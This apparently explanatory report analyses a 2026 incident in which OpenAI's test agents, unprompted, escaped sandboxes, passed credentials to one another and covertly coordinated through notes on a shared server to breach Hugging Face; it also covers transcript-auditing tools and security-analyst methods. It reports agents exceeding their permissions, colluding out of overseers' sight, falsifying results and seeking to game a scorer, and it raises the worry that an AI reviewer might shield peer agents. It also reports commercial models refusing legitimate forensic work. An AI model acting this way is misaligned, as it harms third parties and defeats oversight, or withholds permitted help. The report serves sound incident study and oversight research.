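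In the guide's example, agents did unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks. The researchers read some transcripts by hand, which suggested that the agents were refusing parts of the work. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrased them in many ways. The researchers then asked a model to place each transcript in one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. In early trials, this model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers had to make its instructions clearer.

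To validate a scanner, the guide recommends choosing transcripts from every category, including ones the scanner did not flag, and having people label them without seeing its answers. Several people should label anything subjective. The researchers then compare the labels with the scanner's output, often through two measures:

- *precision = real cases flagged ÷ all flags*
- *recall = real cases flagged ÷ all real cases*

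The F1 score is *2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*, and reaches 1 only if the scanner makes no mistakes. The refusal scanner scored 0.998 on 400 samples. When the researchers reviewed its results, they also noticed agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible, so they widened their definition of refusal.

A refusal is usually easy to recognise, however, and a high F1 score may not carry over to a real collection of transcripts. A classifier that catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would score 0.92 on a test set in which half the transcripts were bad. On 10,000 transcripts, 1% of them bad, it would score 0.26. A balanced test set is sensible, since a random one might contain hardly any bad transcripts, but the auditor then has to recalculate the results for the behaviour's real frequency.

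Labelling is a bigger obstacle for an incident like July's. Reading 100 transcripts in full would take one person more than two and a half years. A single context window would take about ten hours, but some behaviour makes sense only across several windows. The guide lists as open questions how large a validation set should be, how reliability declines with length, and how much results vary between runs of the same scanner. It also advises researchers to repeat the validation whenever they switch models, even to a better one.

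These tools have been most convincing where researchers could test a finding by acting on it. In 2025 the research group Transluce used its tool Docent to analyse agents' attempts at InterCode, a test that includes hacking tasks, and found that the agents had tried to use software packages missing from their environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was correct. Dubois and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also cite that centre's work on cheating in agent tests, where a scan can identify tasks with loopholes so that the people running the test can close them.

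An auditor of a past incident rarely gets such confirmation. Nobody can rerun the events of July with one agent removed to test an explanation of the attack.

### How well models find errors in long transcripts

*TRAIL*, published by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues in May 2025, was one of the first benchmarks for finding errors in AI agents' transcripts. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts, some from single agents and some from teams. A model had to locate each error and identify its type. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did both with only 11% accuracy.

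A year later, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) got far higher scores in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* by having GPT-5.4 judge each step separately and then adding some checks of the whole run. The table shows the share of each reader's reported errors that had both the right location and the right type.

| Reader | Web research by a team of agents | Programming by a single agent |
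|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole transcript (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole transcript (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The newer model did no better than the old one when it read the whole transcript at once, so nearly all the improvement came from the method. Some of the programming transcripts didn't fit into GPT-5.4's context window. However, the researchers work for Deepchecks, whose tool they were testing, and this measure does not count errors that the reader failed to report. In October 2026 Sanayei and colleagues reported that Sauron beat two other systems on TRAIL, but they measured the share of annotated errors that each system found, so their scores can't be compared directly with these.

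Madvil and colleagues also criticise TRAIL's labels. In one transcript, an agent made the same malformed request several times, and the annotators sometimes marked the error at the model's step and sometimes at the tool's. So a reader could lose points for a reasonable answer.

Their step-by-step method can itself miss problems. In one run, an agent was supposed to find two figures from a YouTube video but made them up. Judging each step separately revealed the invented figures and a malformed request. Only the checks on the whole run detected the poor search and futile repetition, but they missed the malformed request. An auditor needs both kinds of check, but July's transcripts were far too long for a model to read even one agent's whole run at once.

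Finding where a run first went wrong remains difficult. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on this task, using a benchmark of 1,423 runs with about 31 steps each. The best model located the first mistake in 26.8% of programming runs and 32.3% of runs in which agents operated a computer, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. Newer models are more capable than all six and may do better. Two human annotators agreed quite well on the location (kappa = 0.73), so vague questions can't be the main reason for the models' low scores.

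Other results follow the same pattern. The system in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found the critical failure 34% of the time on average across several benchmarks, but 24% of the time on programming runs that averaged about 120 steps. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports accuracy of 54% to 57% for decisive errors near the middle of a run, but only 19% to 26% for those in the first fifth. When the system misses an early mistake, it tends to identify the later step where the consequences become obvious. People who use audits to prevent another incident particularly need to know how the last one began.

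### Shared blind spots

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading in July, had also taken part in the incident. The research model that produced the other transcripts came from the same company. A model that resembles the agents it reviews may miss the same things they do and accept their excuses.

None of this requires dishonesty. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem in safety research done by AI. It argues that models which share training data and internal parameters are likely to make related mistakes, so agreement among their results may be weaker evidence than it appears. Training models to satisfy human judges could also leave behind the errors that people are least likely to catch. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a test file in a way that reveals its purpose to the model under test. A human researcher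 would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

The second analysis agent's July review of the malicious code change fits this concern. It was supposed to correct the first agent's account, but it was even more sympathetic to the attacker. One case can't show how often this happens, and another company's model might have done the same. That is worth testing, but a company may be reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's model.

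A model could also deliberately protect other agents. Sloan imagines one that reads all 1.2 million entries and reports that it found nothing. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have detected it. They point out that the model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and they worry that reading about this cooperation could have made it more likely to think of colluding.

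Greenblatt says that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage. Missing data, invented differences and a thousand pages of analysis would have caused most of the difficulty in understanding the records even if the AI reading them had been completely honest. Deception would add a further problem, because a more capable AI would make fewer honest mistakes but would also be harder to catch if it were dishonest.

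### Whether AI readers will catch up

Greenblatt believes that incidents are getting harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at helping people understand them. His main evidence is the July investigation, where the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but those agents were still not easy to oversee. He expects later incidents to be larger, perhaps involving teams of agents that run entire companies, and he expects the agents to be more capable than people.

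This is first-hand evidence of how hard the work was, but weaker evidence of a trend, because one investigation cannot show which of two things is growing faster. Limited time also caused some of the difficulty. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and had most of the transcripts for only the last two.

Researchers who build reading tools are more optimistic, though they were writing about ordinary agent failures, not responding to Greenblatt. Madvil and colleagues conclude from the TRAIL results that models are limited by the method of reading, not by their ability. If so, auditors could improve quickly without waiting for better models. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on their human labels, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger models they had tested. It also worked on scientific tasks, though it was trained only on programming and computer use.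 They present this as a practical way to oversee increasingly autonomous AI.

The cost is also falling. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron checked 100 runs against an average of 26 criteria each for just under $300. It cost 23% less than its closest competitor and was more accurate. An AI reader that had to cite a source for every claim would probably have caught the invented differences between datasets in July, but not necessarily the data missing from the figure.

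All these tools benefit from being told roughly what to look for. Sauron starts with a list of criteria, and TRAIL has a fixed set of error types. Better readers would have made July's late sweep for falsified results more reliable, but a person or a model still had to think of running it. A sufficiently good model might notice unexpected problems on its own. July's open-ended search is mixed evidence for this, since it found real conflicts between agents but also made many claims that turned out to be wrong.

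Sloan suggests another approach, a model that makes only simple judgements but has a context window large enough to hold a whole incident. For the July incident, the window would need to hold at least 1.3 billion tokens if the transcripts averaged a million each. Such a model could compare any two agents without relying on other readers' summaries.

Cheaper reading will not necessarily let auditors catch up, because the same fall in prices makes agents cheaper to run. If the number of agents doubles, the price of reading has to halve to keep the cost of reading every transcript once the same. If auditors had to compare every pair of agents, the price would have to fall to a quarter. Most pairs never interact, so the required drop is probably somewhere in between. The optimists' benchmarks don't measure it because each of their transcripts records a separate task.

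The investigators say that a similar investigation without AI would have been infeasible in the time they had, and that AI let them understand the incident much faster. Greenblatt and the optimists disagree about whether AI's help will remain good enough as incidents grow.

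## How security analysts track human attackers, and what changes with AI agents

Companies searched huge logs for traces of intruders long before they had AI agents to audit. Security analysts, who detect, investigate and attribute break-ins, use software to pick out suspicious entries instead of reading the logs from beginning to end. They form a hypothesis about what an intruder did, then look for evidence that would confirm or refute it. Hugging Face's staff worked this way in July 2026, when they investigated hundreds of agents without knowing who was running them. They established a great deal about what the agents had done to the company's systems, but they could not tell how many agents there were, and their first explanation of the motive was probably wrong in an important respect.

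### From a log entry to a known attacker

In large organisations, a security operations centre usually tracks attackers. This team monitors the organisation's computers and networks.

1. Servers, laptops and network equipment send their logs to one central system.
2. Software raises an alert when an entry matches a written rule, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious program, or when activity departs from the normal pattern, as when an accountant's login suddenly copies thousands of files.
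3. An analyst triages the alerts, deciding which to dismiss and which to pursue.
4. For those worth pursuing, analysts ask what the account or machine did before and after, and which other machines it contacted.
5. They reconstruct the intrusion in order, from the way in to the last action, and list what the intruder took or changed.
6. They try to attribute it by comparing it with earlier intrusions.

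*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, follows one case at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. On 9 November 2021 an attacker tried several of the centre's servers without success. At 03:42 the next morning the attacker found a badly configured database that accepted the connection, and two minutes later downloaded three files to the database's server. The attacker then used this server to scan other computers and guess passwords.

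The network monitor raised about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 recorded the same kind of login attempt. Only one alert involved the attacker's own address. The rest came from the compromised server's later activity, so analysts had to work backwards to find how the attacker got in. They blocked the server but did not restore a copy of it for forensic examination until 23 December, six weeks later.

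To attribute an intrusion, analysts look for things that attackers find hard to change. Two intrusions that use the same rented servers, or a program that nobody else seems to have, may be the work of the same people. Analysts also look at working hours, since an intruder who is active from nine to six in a country's time zone and stops for its public holidays probably works there.

Analysts can follow a group of attackers for years without knowing anyone's name. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of the Google-owned investigation firm Mandiant, refers to one espionage group only as UNC6201. Clues to a group's identity are never conclusive, because attackers can rent servers abroad, work at night or copy another group's tools.

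### Too many alerts

Volume causes the most trouble during triage. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raised an alert when nothing had happened, and two disagreed. The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven centres, five of which were in the UK.

The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst's description of the alarms that the team at a single centre still had to look at. It isn't a measurement, and other estimates varied a lot. One respondent thought one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another thought 50 in 200 were.

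In the interviews, analysts attributed most "false positives" to what one of them called benign triggers. In these cases, the software correctly detects what its rule describes, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may flag outdated versions of Java, a common programming platform, at a company that knowingly keeps them to run old systems.

Some rules are crude. One company sold a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. Because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, each sale set off a database attack alarm.

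A better rule would fix the furniture alarm but not the Java one, because judging the Java alarm requires knowing what the company has decided to allow. One team of analysts couldn't explain a surge of unusual network traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling the analysts or the networking staff who sat next to them. An auditor of AI agents will often lack this kind of context, since a deleted archive can be sabotage or what somebody asked for.

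Yang and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that the Illinois centre's network monitor raised between 2018 and 2022. At least 27% recorded failed attacks, and harmless activity triggered 49%. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. The monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and the centre's security team had nine members. If all nine had spent eight hours every day only on alerts, they would have had between 2 and 11 seconds per alert. From 2020, a program handled some of the alerts.

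Four of the 11 successful attacks on the centre in those years could not have been detected from the network alerts. These figures come from one research centre whose network is unusually open to outsiders, so a bank's figures would probably be different.

Analysts are fairly good at judging individual alarms but not at explaining their judgements. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 staff at one security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. They decided correctly in 83% of cases but hardly ever gave a correct justification. Weak explanations may be acceptable when a team only has to decide what to look at next, but they are a bigger problem in an audit, where other people need to check the reasoning.

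Fatigue makes all this worse. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite a burnout rate of 71% among security operations staff. They expect reviewers of AI agents to face the same flood of alerts, and also to often need expertise in an agent's field to judge its decisions. For instance, a reviewer has to know something about banking to judge whether a bank's agent was right to reject a customer.

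### How long intruders go unnoticed

Attackers often go unnoticed for weeks. Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, and in the rest they presumably learned of the intrusion from someone else.

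The Illinois centre was much faster, detecting 66% of successful attacks on the same day. Mandiant probably sees harder cases, since organisations tend to call in outside investigators for serious incidents. But even in Illinois, the investigation after an attack took 53 days on average, and 65% of the attacks needed more than one analyst.

Hugging Face was quick by these standards, cutting off the agents about two and a half days after they got into its servers. In fourteen days, the agents could have done far more damage.

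Evidence can also be lost during a long delay. Kutscher describes espionage software that stayed hidden for nearly 400 days at organisations that typically keep logs for 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in was gone by the time anyone looked.

### What makes people trackable

Much of the analysts' method depends on assumptions about human attackers. There are usually few of them, they work limited hours, their habits are fairly stable, and they reuse tools that took effort to build. They come from outside the organisation and want something recognisable, such as money or secrets. These assumptions are not always true of people, but they hold often enough to be useful, whereas most of them did not hold for the July agents.

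When an intrusion has only a few operators, analysts can treat it as a single series of connected actions. Criminals have already made this less reliable by specialising, with one group breaking in and then handing over access to another. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But that still involves only two groups, while roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Analysts might tell two gangs apart by their style, but this would be harder with the agents because nearly all of them were copies of one model.

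Human attackers also have to sleep. In a commentary on the attack published by SANS, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee points out that an AI attacker doesn't pause between phases or tire of failing. Most response plans assume that an attacker will do both. A defender who expects a lull after the break-in may plan to use it to gather evidence before acting, but in July there would have been no lull.

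The timing of the agents' activity could also have misled an analyst. OpenAI had started the test on a Tuesday, and the agents got in when they found a way. But about two thirds of the actions that Hugging Face recovered fell on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, which could look like an attacker waiting until the staff had gone home. The number of actions then halved from Saturday to Sunday. The more likely explanation is that many agents stopped at once early on Sunday, but in a human intrusion such a drop might mean that some of the attackers were asleep.

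Agents do have habits, but these are only partly useful for tracking them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs of an AI attacker that include many simultaneous actions, repeated actions, invented text in the logs and routes that no human would take. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* adds that skilful moves routinely gave way to malformed and pointless commands. These signs convinced Hugging Face's staff that they were dealing with agents. However, habits that all copies of a model share can at best identify the model. In July they did not identify even that, and Hugging Face's first disclosure stated that the model was still unknown.

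Reused tools have been losing value as evidence for some time. Kutscher already advises defenders not to rely only on lists of known malicious programs and addresses, because attackers change both too quickly. Agents can write a new tool whenever they need one. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents in that intrusion sent instructions and results through more than a hundred single-use addresses on an ordinary public service, and through other public sites that would not look suspicious in a log.

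But they also carelessly reused a common key to disguise much of their traffic, and left keys where Hugging Face could find them. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that staff found after decoding the traffic.

Analysts look for signs that someone has entered from outside, and this approach failed most clearly at OpenAI. Agents there first built a message board in May, using login details that OpenAI had given them for downloading software. They didn't need to exploit any flaw, and a rule that looks for unauthorised logins would not detect this. Companies have a similar problem with human insiders. Mandiant found that North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities, went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, the same as for espionage.

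An attacker's purpose matters because it suggests where to look next. Analysts who think an intruder wants money will check the payment systems and the backups. But analysts would struggle to guess that an intruder had broken into one company's servers to find out how another company marks a test.

### People with AI and agents on their own

How far these assumptions fail depends on what people do during an attack that uses AI. When a human group uses AI as one of its tools, the usual methods still work fairly well. Kutscher describes malicious programs that consult a language model during an attack, and one that looks for AI tools on the victim's computer and uses them to search its files. People still choose the targets and run the operation. Mandiant attributes the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and technical failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became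 the direct result of AI.

A person can also direct agents that do much of the intrusion. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it linked to China. According to the wiki page *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to coordinate reconnaissance and intrusion against about 30 targets. The page mainly covers a different campaign, in which one operator used two AI systems to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks, a scale that would previously have required a team.

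In both campaigns AI let a few people do more, but those people still had a purpose. Their choice of targets reveals something about them, even if an agent typed every command. But analysts who estimate a group's size from its output would now overestimate it. They might mistake the Mexican operator for a whole team.

Newer reports describe attacks with less human involvement. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, by an agent it named Jadepuffer. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that Sysdig soon found a new version that targeted trained AI models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Even if no person supervised the attack, somebody presumably hoped to collect the money, and investigators can try to trace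 the payment.

There was no such person in the Hugging Face attack, and it was not the only attack of its kind. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed within about a month that prototype agents had breached real organisations during testing, without anyone prompting them. Agents had uploaded malicious software packages, adopted fake identities and stolen login details. These other cases show that agents can attack unprompted, but not necessarily in large groups.

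The table gives a rough judgement of how well each assumption holds in the different situations.

| Assumption | People using AI as a tool | A person directing agents | Agents coordinating unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few operators | Holds | Few people, possibly many agents | Fails |
| Limited hours | Mostly holds | Holds only for the person's decisions | Fails |
| Stable habits | Holds | The person's and the model's are mixed | May identify the model but not the agent |
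| Reused tools | Weaker than before | Weak | Weak, though agents share tools |
| Outside origin | Usually holds | Usually holds | Fails at the company running the agents |
| Recognisable purpose | Holds | Holds | May fail |

A victim has to work out which column applies, and the answer can have serious consequences. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it could not have ruled out that a Chinese company's model was responsible. Four days later, Axios still described the attack as unattributed in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*.

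### How Hugging Face detected the attack

Hugging Face already used a language model to triage its security data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several signals revealed the break-in.

Later accounts are less flattering. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system connected the signals but failed to alert the team on call. In noze's summary of the company's detailed timeline, several layers of security software detected something, but the alerts had too low a priority, so nobody pieced together the whole attack while it was happening. Both accounts can be true if the software linked the events without rating them as urgent. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

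The attack itself was also hard to detect. SANS notes that each early probing event was too minor to pass the threshold for attention. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones. A human attacker who fails thousands of times usually gives up or gets caught, but the agents could fail that often with little effort.

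### How it reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face's own logs covered only part of the attack. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base. The computer belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Staff matched the commands in those logs with records from Hugging Face's servers, which let them trace the attack back to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the agents got into the company's servers.

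The last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. In four and a half days, the staff counted about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The daily figures below are from noze.

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
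| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

Working through this by hand was impractical, so the staff turned to AI. They first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers. It helped them decode the agents' disguised traffic, rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from distractions. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

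The METR and Redwood investigators could get a version of OpenAI's model without such safeguards, but a victim can't count on getting one. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia, a forensics instructor at SANS, recommends that investigators have a model of their own ready. Using their own model also avoids the usage limits of commercial services and keeps confidential evidence in-house, which mattered here because the logs contained working credentials.

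Hugging Face could do in hours what the outside investigators at OpenAI found so hard, partly because it had far less to read. If each action takes 50 words to record, 17,600 actions come to 880,000 words, slightly more than a single million-token transcript. The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. Hugging Face was also asking narrower questions, such as which servers the agents had reached and which passwords it had to change.

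It answered many of these questions convincingly. The agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets. They had read one internal database without changing it, and records of network traffic ruled out a bulk download. They had gained the ability to change the company's source code, but its published software still matched the expected digital fingerprints. An analyst can check claims like these against records that the attacker did not write.

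Staff could not answer some other questions. The logs contained thousands of lines of incoherent text that the agents had generated. The agents had also scattered code from the hacking test around the network, and some of this harmless code closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Where staff could not tell the difference, they rebuilt the system from a clean copy, eventually rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure.

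That was a sensible decision for a security team, which can make a server safe without learning what happened on it. But an auditor needs to know what the agents were doing. A clean copy doesn't help with that, and the auditor loses evidence if nobody preserved the old one.

### Why the victim's logs could not show how many agents there were

In its 27 July timeline, Hugging Face wrote about "the agent", in the singular. Its first disclosure had mentioned a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which were the computers the attacker used, but gave no count of separate agents. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the transcripts, later counted about 700 agents that had joined the attack.

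If all 700 agents left traces, the 17,600 recovered actions average about 25 per agent, while the agents' transcripts often held millions of tokens. Most of what they read, planned and tried on OpenAI's side never reached a computer that Hugging Face could examine.

The actions it did recover had no reliable label showing which agent took them. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working logins and posted them on the message board for others to use. Two agents could then share a login and look like one user, or one agent could use two logins and look like two users.

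The repeated actions that defenders noticed most likely came from parallel copies that had lost track of one another's work, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, as reported by iTnews. OpenAI's account supports a similar explanation for at least one technique, which agents in separate tests reproduced after another agent had used it successfully. In Hugging Face's logs, this could look like one intruder forgetting earlier work, even though the transcripts would show several agents each doing something for the first time.

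### Why the logs could not show the motive

Hugging Face believed that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. The names and contents of the five datasets suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, another hacking test. The intruder had ignored everything else and gone for files that appeared to hold the answers, so getting the answers seemed to be the goal.

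The transcripts later pointed mainly to a different motive, learning how the scorer worked. Hugging Face was not completely wrong, because stolen solutions could still have been useful, for example to make a false result look genuine. But it could not have known that the agents could already produce the right flag for any task.

Conclusions that depend on the motive are therefore uncertain too. iTnews reports that the agents failed in their goal because they obtained partial answers to CyberGym but not the answers to ExploitGym. This is a failure only if they mainly wanted the answers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later edited its account to describe the files more cautiously, replacing stronger wording about answer keys with a reference to apparent connections.

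A server log records which account requested a file, when, and whether the request succeeded, but not why the request was made. An agent trying to copy an answer and an agent trying to learn how answers are marked make the same request, so they leave the same entry. More detailed logs would distinguish them only if they went on to do different things. Analysts can often infer a human attacker's goal from experience, since most attackers want one of a few familiar things, but that experience was little help in July.

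### How the two companies identified the attacker

The traditional method of matching infrastructure did identify the source of the attack once both companies compared their evidence. On 20 July, while following up one of its own alerts, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face reported that it had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

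Each of these matches would be weak evidence alone, because credentials leak and many people can use a public service, but together they left little doubt about the company's identity. The method could not show which agent had done what, because all the agents shared the stored files and the server name.

### What each kind of expert adds

Security analysts have several skills that people who study AI models often lack. They can preserve evidence, connect logs from different systems, and recognize normal activity on a company's network. They also expect attackers to lie, so they look for a second record of anything important. That habit would help with the transcripts in which agents falsified results. If such an action touched another company's server, that server's log could show what really happened.

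Analysts can also set traps. SANS recommends planting fake credentials and servers, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. A fake credential has no legitimate use, so an alert about it is very unlikely to come from harmless activity. This would reduce some of the triage overload, though the alert shows only that an agent used the fake credential or server, not why.

Researchers who study models can supply much of the information missing from a victim's logs. They can read an agent's reasoning, recognise text that a model has made up, and judge whether strange behaviour is typical of that model. With enough access, they can put the model in a similar situation and see what it does. They knew to ask what the agents believed about the scorer, which someone looking at a stolen file would be unlikely to think of.

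The two kinds of expert worked on different parts of the July incident. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings of its technical investigation, while METR and Redwood assessed how the models had behaved. Analysts could also combine OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. OpenAI's transcripts contained the agents' reasoning but no times for individual actions, and Hugging Face's timeline, which lacked the reasoning, gave times to the minute. Wherever analysts could match a command in a transcript with the same command in Hugging Face's logs, they would have both the reasoning and the time, and could correct the estimated times of the actions around it.

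## What OpenAI's responders saw between May and July 2026

OpenAI's staff had several chances to work out what the agents were doing before Hugging Face was attacked. Unlike outsiders, they could read the transcripts, inspect the servers and stop the tests. Nearly everything known about what they saw and knew comes from OpenAI's technical report. CrowdStrike validated key findings of OpenAI's investigation, but METR and Redwood did not review the company's response.

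### May: notes on a shared server

On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the files through the shared software server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent that was missing a file of protein data left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Its reasoning, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that it doubted the note would work. The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own.

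Someone watching the server would have had little reason to worry. The agents were using login details OpenAI had issued them, and a small text file is easy to overlook on a server full of software.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Around the same time, and within about two weeks of the first request for help, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting out of their sandboxes and accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not name the team or explain what it concluded or whom it told. Agents kept using the board through June.

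This had a consequence that the team may not have foreseen. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In this timeline, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, and that model could benefit from the messages earlier models had left. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one of the training runs for the model that led the July attack. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so the agents that started work in July may already have learned to look for one another.

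### 27 June: the right cause and no stop

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server. One agent obtained the credentials and another used them to create a permanent account. The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep: something was checking which services would respond on machines across the research network. Intruders often do this to find a way to spread.

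The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the server as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. This diagnosis was accurate, and they reached it without reading thousands of transcripts. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. They may have treated the alert as what security analysts call a benign trigger, since agents in a hacking test can be expected to scan things. But OpenAI's network was not one of the agents' targets, and the agents were not supposed to communicate at all. The responders also seem to have missed the administrator account, because the earliest discovery of it that OpenAI mentions was on 5 July. By then the agents had been running their own commands on the server for six days.

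### 5 July: a good repair

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it stopped working. Staff restoring it the next day noticed something unusual and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They found the unauthorised account, unapproved storage areas, scripts that could run commands, and changed settings. From these they correctly concluded that the server was compromised at administrator level.

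OpenAI's responders took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. They removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the route to administrator control and restricted the requests that agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed that day.

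Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. By 16:01 they were leaving one another messages in folder names, a method that did not need the login OpenAI had removed.

The rebuild had also cleared the old message board. Willison's timeline lists this as OpenAI deleting the messages, which could suggest that somebody knew they were there. In a later post, OpenAI described it as a side effect. OpenAI's account fits better with the technical report's statement that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

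### Why the three findings stayed apart

The board had been apparent to other people at OpenAI, however. The table sets out what each group seems to have known.

| What the agents were doing | Team that saw the board in late May | Responders on 27 June | Leaders of the response on 5 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging messages | Saw an agent doing it | Knew | Not apparent to them |
| Getting past network limits | Saw forbidden internet access | Knew they were using the server to reach further | Had some routes blocked, without understanding the wider implications |
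| Controlling the server as administrators | Had not happened yet | Apparently did not know | Knew |

No group had all the information. The loss of information between 27 June and 5 July stands out because both groups were responding to security alerts about the same server, only eight days apart. OpenAI has not explained whether the June responders wrote down their findings, or whether anyone looked them up in July.

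This kind of loss is more likely because security teams usually handle one incident at a time and move on once they have closed the intruder's way in and checked the repair. By that standard, the July response was quick and competent. The responders found and fixed a serious flaw that the vendor had not known about.

But the agents had other ways to reach their goals besides the flaw. After the repair, they still had impossible tasks and could still reach a shared server. Many ran on a model that had trained while the first board was in use. To see why the trouble was likely to return, someone would have had to connect a request for a protein file during a May training run, a network scan during a June hacking test, and an overloaded server in July. These events look unrelated to anyone who doesn't already know about the board.

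The set-up also hid how many agents were involved. Many research workloads shared a login for the server, so a log organised by account would probably have made many agents look like one user. Hugging Face's staff later had a similar problem when they tried to count their attackers.

A clue was available on 5 July. One agent had obtained the administrator credentials and a different one had used them, so the credentials must have passed between agents that were not supposed to have any contact. A responder who investigated how that happened would probably have found the board. But the team could cancel the credentials and rebuild the server without knowing which agent had done what.

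### 19 and 20 July: discovery

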